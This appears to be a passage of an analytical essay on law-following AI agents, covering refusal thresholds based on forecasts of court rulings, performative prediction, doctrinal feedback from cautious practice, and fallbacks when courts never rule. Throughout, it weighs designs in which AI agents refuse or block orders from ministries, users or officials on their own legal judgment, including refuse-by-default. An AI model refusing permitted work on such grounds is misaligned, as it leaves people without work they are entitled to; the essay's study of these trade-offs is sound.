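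These points apply most strongly when a court has ordered or forbidden something, and less when it would merely permit it. If the tribunal orders a ministry to resume a payment, an agent that blocks the payment is defying a judgment. But an agent is not defying the tribunal if it declines to help the ministry stop paying the legislature when the tribunal would only allow this, and the minister can still ask a human official to stop the payments. A developer could therefore treat an expected ruling against the government as enough reason for the agent to refuse, but require more than expected approval before the agent helps weaken an election, a legislature or a court.

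Refusal can still be a serious exercise of power. If AI agents run most of a ministry and decline a lawful order, there may be no human staff left to carry it out, and the company that trained the agents would in practice have the final say. In a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario *AI 2027* proposes that military AI systems facing an ambiguous constitutional crisis could either follow their best interpretation of the law or sit the crisis out and leave it to human soldiers. Sitting out requires less judgment about who is right, but the systems still have to recognize a crisis, and their absence helps whichever side needs them less.

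### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave, which includes standards that go beyond legality. In the late 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions. It also commits to keeping its models out of persecution, mass surveillance and efforts to erode participation in civic processes.

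Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats the rule of law as one of many values for Claude to weigh. It is more explicit about illegitimate power: Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power through a process widely recognized as fair, whether the power remains subject to meaningful checks, and whether the person is acting openly. The constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, whatever the arguments. Anthropic reasons that such seizures have traditionally needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and that AI could make them unnecessary.

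The documents differ most over what happens if the law itself changes. Anthropic says that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them, partly because laws might change to make dangerous concentrations of power easier. OpenAI's rule about applicable laws does not settle whether the law is what a captured court says it is. A model could still refuse the minister's order about the legislature, but its reason would be OpenAI's commitment on civic participation rather than a finding that the order was illegal.

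Neither company tells its models to resolve disputed law by predicting how a court would rule. Their approach gives a model grounds to refuse an order that a captured court would approve, grounds that a prediction of the court's ruling could not provide. But the model then has to judge whether a process is fair or a check is meaningful, using standards that a company's employees wrote and can revise without asking a legislature or a court.

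## How forecasts can change the decisions they predict

An AI's prediction of a ruling may help cause that ruling, even when the court is independent. If millions of AI agents refuse to do something because a court would probably condemn it, they change what people normally do and which disputes reach a judge, and both can affect the next ruling.

### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

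A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

Perdomo and colleagues study models whose release can change the cases and outcomes they predict, a possibility developers usually ignore in training. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better predict the outcomes that occur once people act on that model's predictions. Its developer could retrain it on those cases and outcomes and get the same model back.

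More than one model can be stable. Suppose that medical clinics use AI agents that can answer patients' questions without a nurse checking the answers first. If a patient is harmed and sues for negligence, the court will ask what a careful clinic would have done, which depends partly on what other clinics do. If every clinic sends unchecked answers, there is a 30% chance that a court will find the practice unlawful. If the other clinics have all stopped, a nurse's review has become the standard of care, and there is a 90% chance that a court will rule against a clinic that skips it. The agents refuse to send unchecked answers whenever the forecast chance of an unlawful ruling exceeds 50%. Forecasts of 30% and 90% are therefore both accurate once all the agents act on them.

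| Forecast | What the agents do | Share of rulings against the practice | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Send unchecked answers | 30% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | Refuse | 90% | 0.09 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and stable. A developer who released either model could point to years of rulings that confirmed it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes the general problem that a predictor can actively shape events and still make forecasts that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers in this field look for ways to produce models that do well on the outcomes they bring about, which both of the clinics' models already do.

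The 0.9 forecast does get a better (lower) Brier score, but only because rulings that go one way 90% of the time are easier to predict. If the two probabilities were 0.1 and 0.6, the forecast that lets the clinics carry on would get the better score. In both cases, the difference in scores has nothing to do with patients' safety or with the law as it stood before the agents arrived.

A developer who pursues accuracy alone may reward a model for influencing the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and the chance of heads rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 75% is then stable, because it produces heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% is too high, because it produces heads only about 77%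 of the time. But it gets a slightly better Brier score, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it makes the coin more predictable.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish learning, which improves forecasts by finding patterns in data, from steering, which improves them by making outcomes easier to predict. Training on old rulings does not reward a program for steering. But if a developer keeps adjusting the program based on how accurate its published forecasts are, the program could drift towards forecasts that make courts rule more uniformly.

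The refusal threshold matters too. If the clinics' agents refused at anything above 10%, even a forecast of 0.3 would stop them. Courts would come to see a nurse's review as normal, and a developer who retrained the model on the new rulings would get 0.9. The agents also need a large enough share of the market. If the probability rises in a straight line with the share of clinics that abstain, it reaches 50% when a third of them do:

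0.3 + (0.6 × 1/3) = 0.5

With fewer abstaining and a 50% threshold, new rulings would contradict the 0.9 forecast, and retraining would correct it.

Other forecasts make themselves false. A few shopping agents don't harm a small store's website, but thousands might overload it. If courts rule the visits illegal only when they are that heavy, a forecast of illegality keeps the agents away, and courts then rule the lighter traffic legal. Once the forecast is retrained on those rulings, the agents return. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in outcomes. A threshold at which agents refuse to act can violate that condition, since raising the forecast probability of illegality from 49% to 51% may stop them all at once.

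### Caution that hardens into law

Law-following AI agents are too new for anyone to have seen them change a body of law, so the evidence comes from people and organisations that tried to avoid conduct that an unclear rule might prohibit.

In *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, Gibson (2007) imagines a documentary maker who films a former factory worker singing two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song. American copyright law allows some copying without permission, under a defence called fair use. The defence might well protect her, but she can't be sure, and a lawsuit could halt the film, so she pays for a licence. When courts decide what counts as fair use, they ask whether the copying harms a market for the owner's work. Once enough film-makers have paid for licences, such a market exists, and the next film-maker has a weaker defence. Gibson calls this doctrinal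 feedback.

Gibson (2020), in *Rights Accretion Redux*, illustrates the process with invented figures. A film-maker has an 80% chance of winning at first, but only 20% a few years later, after licensing has spread. An agent that refuses to proceed without a licence when the chance of illegality exceeds 10% would insist on one from the start. Its caution would help create the licensing market that lowers the film-maker's chances, and an agent with a 50% threshold would then refuse too. Gibson admits that he advises his own clients to buy licences even when he is fairly confident they would win, although he knows this contributes to the process he complains about.

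Gibson's most detailed evidence comes from medicine. *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (2008) traces the spread of electronic monitors that record a baby's heart rate continuously during labour, where staff had previously listened at intervals with a stethoscope. American hospitals adopted the monitors in the 1970s, as malpractice suits were multiplying, and by 1980 they used them in 43% of births. A randomized trial in 1976 found that the monitors did not improve outcomes. Nearly all later studies agreed, apart from a reduction in newborn seizures that seemed to have no lasting effects. The monitors also led to more caesareans. Yet their use rose to 62% of births in 1988 and 85% in 2002.

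By then a doctor who preferred the stethoscope was taking a legal risk. An Oklahoma jury had made the largest malpractice award in the state's history against a doctor who failed to use a monitor at a birth in 1978. In 1987 medical researchers described the monitors as the generally accepted standard of care. Even doctors who publicly supported the stethoscope said they would keep using monitors in their own practices.

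Gibson acknowledges that correlation is not causation. Doctors at first believed the monitors saved lives, and manufacturers promoted them, so fear of lawsuits explains the monitors' early spread less well than their continued growth after the clinical trials, when doctors themselves cited that fear as a reason. The history is good evidence that a cautious practice can become a legal standard and survive proof that it doesn't work, but weaker evidence of how common this is, because Gibson chose obstetrics as the field where feedback was most likely to appear.

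Feedback also requires a legal rule that depends on what people do. Gibson's example is a speed limit. A fixed limit of 55 miles per hour stays the same even if everyone drives at 70. But if officials reset the limit every day to the previous day's average speed, drivers who went slightly too fast would keep pushing it up. Negligence law is partly like the limit that resets. The dispute over whether Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers is closer to the fixed limit, because it depends mainly on the wording of a statute.

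A legal rule can loosen when many people act boldly, just as it can tighten when they are cautious. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to scan a house with a thermal imager, at least while such devices were "not in general public use". Gibson takes that qualification to mean that the protection will erode once people get used to the technology. If agents treated a new form of data collection as probably lawful and did it everywhere, they could change what courts regard as a reasonable expectation of privacy. Gibson offers this as an idea for further research, not a finding.

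Better forecasts might weaken doctrinal feedback, since uncertainty makes people overcautious. Several scholars told Gibson that fair use was already more predictable than he had claimed. He replied that in one of their studies even a favourable combination of facts gave the defendant only an 87% chance of winning, and that the study covered only published cases. An agent that accepts at most a 10% chance of illegality would still buy the licence, because the chance of losing is 13%. Forecasting therefore reduces the problem only where it can bring the chance of illegality below the agent's threshold.

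### Procedures that count as compliance

Courts may also take a company's own procedures as evidence that it obeyed the law. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied this in American discrimination cases and called it legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates help determine what that law means. Employers introduced grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which came to symbolise compliance inside the organisations and then influenced judges' ideas of compliance.

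Krieger, Best and Edelman studied the consequences in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, using a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers did much better when judges treated the existence of such procedures as a sign of fairness without examining whether they worked. Both articles use the same data, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The result is also a correlation, and judges may have relied on the procedures most readily when the employee's other evidence was weak.

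A record showing that an agent made a forecast before it acted, and that the forecast was below the agent's threshold, would look much like an employer's anti-harassment policy. A judge might accept the record as proof that the company took reasonable care. The forecast would then have helped to produce the favourable ruling it predicted, even if the model behind it was poor. Nobody has yet documented a case of this, but employers' success with anti-harassment policies makes it plausible.

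### Disputes that no judge hears

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit had the chance to decide who "accesses" Amazon when a shopper uses Perplexity's Comet browser. It had that chance only because Perplexity had ignored Amazon's objection. A cautious agent would have read the 2016 precedent, forecast a probable violation and stayed off Amazon's site. Amazon would then have had no reason to sue, and the 2016 precedent would have remained the best available guide.

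Even a modest number of refusals could greatly reduce how often such cases reach court. If people do something 100,000 times a year and one act in 10,000 leads to a court ruling, judges get ten chances a year to reconsider the law. If agents become responsible for 95% of those acts and refuse them all, judges get one chance every two years. The agents' forecasts also become harder to correct, because a refused act produces no ruling that could show the forecast was wrong.

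The legal scholar Bart Custers argued in 2023 that perfect enforcement of the law by technology impedes the development of legal systems. Lawfare's proceedings cite him in support of letting AI agents obey some laws imperfectly. The proceedings also warn that automatic compliance could give force to rules that authorities rarely enforce, even where legislators never meant them to be applied so strictly.

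Automatic compliance may hold back legal change more than automatic enforcement does. The proceedings cite a news report that Zurich had scrapped a speed camera after it issued millions in fines. Drivers who receive fines can appeal, complain to newspapers and vote. An agent that silently keeps to the limit produces no fines and perhaps no complaints. But this is an argument about incentives, and no one has measured a slowdown in legal change. Legislatures can still change a law that nobody breaks, and people can still do for themselves what their agents refuse to.

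Forecasts can also keep a case from reaching judgment after someone has sued. In the earlier example of a $100,000 claim, the two sides went to trial because they disagreed widely about who would win. If both trusted a forecast that gave the claimant a 50% chance, she would accept anything above $35,000 and the defendant would pay up to $65,000, so they would settle and create no precedent. Stiglitz points out that the cases with the most potential to change the law are often near-certain losers under existing law, which makes them especially likely to settle. He worries that heavy reliance on forecasts could reduce innovation in the law, and cites a 2025 paper by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett that links predictions to the beliefs that lead people to settle.

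In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) expects AI to have the opposite effect by making lawyers cheaper. If each side in the $100,000 claim faces costs of $15,000, they can settle even when their estimates differ by up to 30 percentage points. If AI cuts those costs to $3,000 each, they go to trial whenever their estimates differ by more than six points.

Thompson thinks legal change will speed up most in tort law, which often governs disputes between strangers. In contract and property law, AI could also help people write more complete agreements, which would prevent some disputes. He notes that overwhelmed courts might raise their fees and cancel out the speedup.

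His argument and Stiglitz's can both be right, because AI may narrow the disagreement between the parties while also making trials cheaper. It is not known which effect will be larger. But cheaper trials don't help courts settle a question that never becomes a dispute because every agent has refused to act.

### Judges who see the forecast

Forecasts can influence decisions more directly if judges consult the same kind of model as the agents do. McBride describes legal AI tools as "engines of influence". A tool that finds cases, ranks them by importance or writes a first draft affects which options a judge considers, even if she makes the final decision. McBride reports that senior judges in England and Wales have endorsed systems that predict judgments.

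There is little direct evidence about how a forecast of a judge's own ruling would affect the judge, and experiments with other kinds of information give mixed results. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported in 2006 that German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter chose sentences of about eight months when the dice came up high and five when they came up low, even though they knew the number was meaningless. But when Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a score estimating an arrested person's risk had little overall effect on the judge's bail decisions. Neither experiment tested a forecast of how a court would rule, which a judge might find either more relevant or more insulting.

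A simple model shows how much the strength of the influence matters. Let b be the share of similar cases in which judges would condemn an act without help, f the forecast, and w the weight they give it. The share they actually condemn is

(1 − w) × b + w × f

Suppose that judges would condemn the conduct in 40% of cases without a forecast, but the model mistakenly forecasts 80%. If judges give the forecast a weight of one half, they condemn it in 60% of cases. A developer who retrains the model on those rulings gets a forecast of 60%. Repeating the process gives 50%, then 45%, and the error gradually disappears. If judges simply followed the forecast, every forecast would prove correct, and retraining would never reveal the mistake.

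This model leaves out precedent, and precedent can make the error last. Perdomo and colleagues assume that releasing the same predictive model at two times produces the same outcomes. Courts do not satisfy that assumption, because a judge who condemns an act under the influence of a bad forecast gives later judges a reason to condemn it. Those judges might condemn it even if they never see a forecast.

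The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a non-binding ethical charter that covers judges' use of AI. Its Commission for the Efficiency of Justice adopted the charter in December 2018. One of the charter's five principles is that AI should remain under the user's control, so a judge must be able to review the decisions and data behind a result and must remain free to depart from it. This rules out a weight of 1, at least on paper, but a forecast may still influence a judge who is free to depart from it, just as the dice influenced the German lawyers who were free to ignore them. The charter also lists predicting court decisions among the uses that need more scientific study first.

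### Ways to weaken the effect

A developer could have the agent forecast what a court would do if nobody had seen or acted on the forecast. In the clinics' case, that forecast would be 0.3, because courts reach 0.9 only after the agents have changed normal practice. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats releasing a model as an intervention, like giving a drug, with its own causal effect on the outcome. To measure that effect, a researcher needs variation in the forecasts people receive, such as clinics whose agents got no forecast or a different one.

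The difficulty grows with time. After ten years in which every agent refused, nobody can observe clinics that never had the forecast. A clinic that then acted on the 0.3 figure would face actual judges who condemn the practice 90% of the time. So the uninfluenced forecast is most useful before the agents are widely used, when their developers can still avoid setting the standard by accident.

A test case needs someone willing to act, and a developer could let an agent go ahead despite a forecast of illegality if the possible harm is small and reversible, the user understands the risk, and the agent acts openly enough for the other side to sue. Perplexity would have failed the last condition because it did not transmit the label identifying its agent. American courts can also sometimes declare what the law requires before anyone breaks it, if the parties already have a real dispute. Either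 route costs more than a single shopper would spend over a small purchase, so companies or public-interest groups would probably have to pay.

People who follow an unclear rule can also agree not to be overcautious. In 2007 Gibson thought this practically impossible, but he later wrote that he was happy to have been wrong. Documentary makers published a statement of best practices in fair use in 2005 and persuaded their insurers to accept it. AI developers could coordinate more easily because there are far fewer of them than film-makers. But a joint statement about what their agents will treat as lawful would also give a handful of companies a large influence over what becomes normal, and so over the law.

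Courts could break the connection by giving less weight to common practice. They already do this to some extent in patent law, where Gibson found that doctrinal feedback was weaker, partly because judges were more sceptical of licences as evidence. In a 2006 copyright case, *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, a federal appeals court held that an owner cannot take over a market for fair uses merely by starting to sell licences in it. In the clinics' case, a judge could ask why the other clinics stopped sending unchecked answers. If they stopped only because their agents expected to lose in court, their caution is weak evidence of what is safe for patients.

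Stiglitz proposes that courts manage the information that forecasters depend on. Courts control when they announce which judges will hear a case, whether opinions name their authors, and how they structure their decisions. A court that announced its panel late, for example, would give the parties less time to settle based on those judges' records.

France has gone further with a 2019 court reform law that forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Violations carry penalties of up to five years in prison. The ban is on profiling individuals, so companies may still forecast what French courts in general will do. The ban may not reduce accuracy much in ordinary lawsuits, since Lera and colleagues found in American cases that knowing the judge did little to improve predictions once a model had the outcomes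 of similar cases.

Such limits make courts harder to scrutinise. Researchers found the large differences between Miami's asylum judges by comparing individual judges' decisions, the kind of analysis the French law restricts. Hiding data also does not prevent a forecast from changing the law. If every clinic's agent relied on the same forecast, it could lead them all to stop even if missing data made it less accurate, and courts could then treat their caution as the standard of care.

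## Questions that no court has decided or will decide

The predictive approach depends on a court eventually ruling. Courts will never review some legal duties, especially those of government officials. Many questions about AI could reach a court but have not, or have reached only one or two trial judges. An agent can still produce a probability in these situations, but its developer needs to know what the number is based on.

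### Duties that courts never review

American federal courts decide only justiciable disputes, meaning those a court can hear and resolve. A person who sues must usually have suffered a concrete personal injury, so a citizen who only wants the government to obey the Constitution normally can't sue. Courts also decline to decide "political questions", which they think the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. Other disputes never reach court because the decisions are secret and people don't know about them. Government lawyers therefore settle the meaning of many rules that bind the executive branch.

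The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the Justice Department, answers many of these questions. In March 2011 President Obama ordered air strikes in Libya without asking Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. The office concluded in an opinion dated April 1 that he did not need approval, because the strikes served important national interests and would be limited in nature, scope and duration. Ten members of the House of Representatives sued. A federal trial judge dismissed their case that October without deciding whether the strikes were lawful. He ruled that the members lacked standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of injury that lets someone sue.

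Suppose a law-following agent had been asked to help plan the strikes. The chance that any court would hold them unlawful was close to zero, since judges would almost certainly refuse to decide. But the chance would have been nearly as low for a much larger war. An agent that took a low chance as permission would disregard every duty that courts do not enforce.

O'Keefe and colleagues call the existence of such rules "perhaps the most important" practical limit on the predictive approach. They explain this only briefly, but it fits the rest of their argument, because they most want law-following AI in government, where courts most often leave legal questions undecided.

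The agent could instead forecast the opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel. The office publishes some of its opinions and usually follows its earlier ones, so its views may be fairly predictable. But it advises the president whose powers are in question. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, a power he usually delegates to the attorney general and through him to this office. They ask, but don't answer, whether a law would intrude on the president's authority if it required agents that sometimes reject those interpretations. If so, a government agent would have to accept the legal views of the official it was supposed to restrain.

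### Questions that courts have not settled

Other questions are open only because AI is new. One is what it means for an AI agent to know or intend something. Suppose an agent selling a used car for its owner writes to a buyer that the car has never been in an accident, but a repair bill in the files the owner gave the agent shows that it has. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, makes it an offence to obtain property with a false written statement only if the person making the statement knows it is false or is reckless about whether it is.

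O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways for a court to decide whether the agent knew. A court could hold that an agent knows whatever someone has put into it, in which case having been given the repair bill would be enough. It could instead look at the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. If the bill never appears there, that would suggest the agent did not know, although they warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers who study the inner workings of models might one day supply better evidence. A forecast about the car sale depends on which of these methods courts adopt, and past rulings about human sellers are little help in predicting that choice.

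Some scholars doubt that the question makes sense. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo's view that little is gained "by pretending contemporary robots exhibit anything like intent." O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may largely be a disposition to pursue a goal, which a machine can have whether or not it has feelings. They add that a developer can often avoid the issue by building an agent that never makes false statements to obtain property, regardless of what it knows.

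Courts have ruled on AI and copyright, but their rulings conflict. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal trial court in California ruled two days apart on whether the fair use defence lets companies train language models on books without permission. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* reports that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found training on lawfully acquired books "quintessentially transformative". He meant that it used the books for a very different purpose. He rejected the defence for millions of pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a central library.

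In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company and found the training highly transformative. But Meta won on a record with no evidence of harm to the market for the authors' books, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Judge Chhabria thought that AI-written books could dilute that market, and that training without permission would therefore be illegal in most cases. In *A Contradictory Ruling on Copyright*, aicentral objects that copyright does not protect authors from competition by new works that copy nothing, and expects Judge Alsup's view to win.

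Suppose a publisher tells its agent to buy 10,000 romance novels and train a model on them to write more romance novels. Judge Alsup's reasoning suggests that this is fair use, but Judge Chhabria's suggests that it is not if the novelists can show that the new books would take sales from theirs. A program trained only on outcomes might predict that the publisher would win, because it would have recorded both judges' cases as wins for AI companies.

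Higher courts have not resolved the conflict. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers past copying of listed books and leaves the wider argument about training open. The authors suing Meta asked to appeal immediately, but *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'* (Weld, 2026) reports that on July 8 the judge decided to wait until the issue could be appealed with other cases in a "tidy package". The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states has ruled against a defunct legal research startup, but according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court made clear that this was not a generative AI case.

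The dispute over agents that enter websites is further along. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling for Perplexity, and that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. The rest of Amazon's lawsuit continues in the trial court.

Later cases could also come out differently. Judge Smith (2026), writing for the appeals panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Many agents could instead use a browser that runs on the developer's own servers. The ruling is much less informative about those agents, and courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow it for any agent.

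### What a forecast of 50% can mean

Suppose the publisher's agent puts the chance that its romance project is illegal at 50%. It may simply have too little information. A standard formula for estimating a probability from few observations, Laplace's rule of succession, treats every possible probability as equally likely at the start. After n comparable rulings, k of them against the conduct, it gives

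p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

p is 1/2 both with no rulings and with 50 rulings against the conduct out of 100 (51/102). One more ruling against the conduct raises p to 67% in the first case but only to 50.5% in the second. An agent that reports only the 50% hides this difference.

Even an agent with plenty of information may be unable to do better than 50%, because judges disagree or because the law gives no answer. Let q be the probability that a particular judge would condemn the act. If the agent does not know which judge will decide, its uncertainty about the outcome divides into two parts:

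p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

When p is 50%, the left side is 0.25. If half the judges would certainly condemn the act and half would certainly allow it, the first term on the right is zero and the variance is 0.25, so all the uncertainty is about who the judge will be. If every judge finds the arguments evenly balanced, the variance is zero and all the uncertainty is about how each judge will decide. Real cases usually fall between these extremes. For example, if half the judges would condemn with a probability of 90% and half with 10%, the first term is 0.09 and the variance is 0.16.

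| Why the forecast is 50% | What would move it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | More research, or a few new rulings | Whether an agent "knows" what is in its files |
| Judges who would split | The judge's name, or a ruling from a higher court | Training a model on romance novels to write more of them |
| Law that gives no answer | Only the decision itself | A rule whose wording and purpose support both sides equally |

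The examples are rough because nobody has polled judges on them. Lawyers disagree about whether anything belongs in the last row. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish indeterminate law from law that is merely hard to discern, while Dworkin thought legal questions almost always have a right answer.

The refusal threshold applies to all these forecasts in the same way, because the expected loss from acting depends only on p. But the agent's next step should depend on why the forecast is uncertain. Research or legal advice helps mainly when the agent lacks information. If judges would split, a ruling from a higher court would help everyone who faces the question.

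The reason for the 50% also affects whether acting would be disobedience. If the law gives no answer, the agent is not breaking any existing rule, though a court may later hold its principal liable. Judges who find a criminal statute's wording evenly balanced are supposed to apply the rule of lenity, which favours the accused. For a truly ambiguous statute, the predicted chance of a ruling against the accused should therefore be well below 50%, unless judges ignore lenity or disagree about whether the statute is ambiguous.

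### Ways to act without a ruling

Developers have at least six fallback methods when court decisions give an agent little guidance. For this comparison, a method counts as prediction if a later event could show that its answer was wrong.

| Fallback | What it assumes | Is it still prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent as if it were human | Rules written for people suit software | Yes, if it forecasts how courts would treat a person |
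| Forecast a hypothetical court | Judges would reason as they do in related cases | Only if a court may one day rule |
| Measure disagreement among interpreters | The panel covers the reasonable readings of the rule | No |
| Reason by analogy | The agent knows which similarities matter | Only if it is estimating what judges will find similar |
| Seek a declaratory ruling | There is a real dispute, and the act can wait | No, because the court answers |
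| Refuse by default | Needless refusals do little harm | No |

**Treating the agent as human.** A literal forecast about an agent's own conduct can be absurdly lenient. The Ninth Circuit regards Perplexity's assistant as a tool, not a person, so the assistant itself can never violate the computer access statute. The as-if-human rule that Kolt and colleagues describe would close this gap. They find some support in a California law on advanced AI, which refers to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. *Superintelligence and Law* notes the same wording in New York's RAISE Act. Both statutes use the comparison only to describe certain risks, not to require agents to obey every law that binds people.

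The rule gives the forecaster many more cases to learn from, because courts have been judging people for centuries. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which human to compare the agent with, and a court might treat the shopper's friend differently from a Perplexity employee. Balkin observes that people substitute machines for humans only in some ways and for some purposes, often opportunistically. A company might want its agent to count as the shopper's friend when it seeks access to Amazon, but as a mere tool when a buyer claims that the agent lied to him. The developer should therefore choose the comparison before it knows which one favours its customers.

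Legal rules about state of mind need a similar adjustment for the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. In the car sale, a reasonable person who could read every file in seconds would have found the repair bill. But that standard is stricter than the one the law applies to an ordinary seller, so it is partly a new rule.

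**Forecasting a hypothetical court.** For the romance novels, this fallback is the same as the ordinary forecast, since an appeals court may well rule on the question. For the Libya strikes, the agent would have to imagine judges willing to decide a dispute that real judges refused to decide. It could use related cases, such as the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The agent would then treat the duty as real, which it would not do under a literal forecast. But nobody could check the forecast, and the imagined judges might defer to the president more on bombing than on seizing steel mills.

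A developer could partly test the method on questions that courts first avoided and later answered. In 1946 the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to election districts with very unequal populations. It agreed to hear such challenges in 1962, and in 1964 it held that a state's legislative districts must have roughly equal populations. A model trained only on texts from before 1962 could try to forecast the 1964 ruling. But there are few such examples, and the questions that courts eventually take up may be unlike the ones they never do.

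**Measuring disagreement.** He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure how much reasonable interpreters disagree about whether some conduct complies with a rule. They call a way of reading a rule reasonable if it relies on the text, has a legal or practical justification, and leads to coherent reasoning. They then score the disagreement by its entropy,

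H = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach answer y. With logarithms to base 2, five interpreters who agree score 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.72 and a 3–2 split scores 0.97.

The researchers used five open language models as interpreters. They turned 56 principles from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into rules and asked each model whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%. The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and told all the models to use the same interpretive strategy, one of 12, such as reading the rule narrowly or according to its broad purpose. Disagreement usually fell, though how much depended on the rule and the strategy.

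The panel doesn't depend on court decisions, so a developer could use it even for the duties of presidents. It could also help an agent recognise hard cases. But an agent cannot decide what to do from the score alone, because a 4–1 split in favour of legality has the same entropy as a 4–1 split against it. The models may also agree because they learned from similar texts. The study by He and colleagues is only indirect evidence about law, because it tested a company's principles, which can be much vaguer than statutes.

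Agreement is even weaker evidence when it results from the developer's instructions. If a developer tells every model to be a textualist, the models may agree even though half the country's judges read the statute differently. Restricting the interpretive strategies also doesn't guarantee more agreement, although He and colleagues suggest that in theory it should. If an act complies under nine of ten strategies, and the developer keeps only one of those nine and the tenth, entropy rises from 0.47 to 1.

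Lawyers usually approach a new question by comparing it with decided cases. Judge Smith considered two. The first, a 2016 precedent, went against Power Ventures, which had kept causing messages to go out through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. In the second, from 2022, a trial court declined to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users. Perplexity's assistant does more than record, but Perplexity's servers never contact the store. Judge Smith found neither case a perfect match and noted that the Power Ventures decision had assumed "access" without discussing it.

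The trial judge chose the 2016 precedent, though she indicated that it was a close call, and an agent that asked only which case looked more similar could easily have done the same. The appeals court decided mainly on the words of the statute. Analogy is therefore useful evidence for a forecast, but an agent that acts directly on the comparison it finds most convincing is using its own legal judgment.

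A company can sometimes get an answer instead of a forecast by seeking a declaratory ruling, in which a court states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to pay or stop. This suits a company that plans to use thousands of shopping agents and already has a store threatening to sue. It can't help with duties that are not justiciable, meaning that courts can't rule on them, because a federal court needs a real dispute even to issue a declaratory ruling. In 1793 the Supreme Court's justices declined to answer President Washington's legal questions about neutrality in a European war, and federal courts have refused to give advisory opinions ever since. Canada's government, however, can refer legal questions to its Supreme Court, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, where Holmes once sat, gives advisory opinions to the governor and legislature. In those places, an agent's developer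 could hope for rulings on some questions that no American federal court would decide.

An AI agent that refuses to act whenever courts have not ruled does not need to predict what they would decide. If the task is buying a kettle, a refusal takes up a few minutes of the shopper's time. But almost everything an agent does is new to the courts in some respect, so it would refuse often. In government, these refusals could stop essential work. Courts have said little about when a president may use force without Congress, yet nearly all American lawyers agree that a president may repel a sudden attack, and an agent that refused to help repel one would be dangerous.

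A developer could combine this default with a panel of interpreters, so that the agent refuses only when the possible harm is severe and reasonable interpreters disagree. The agent would then help repel an attack. It would have refused to help with the Libya strikes, even though the Office of Legal Counsel had told the president he could order them.
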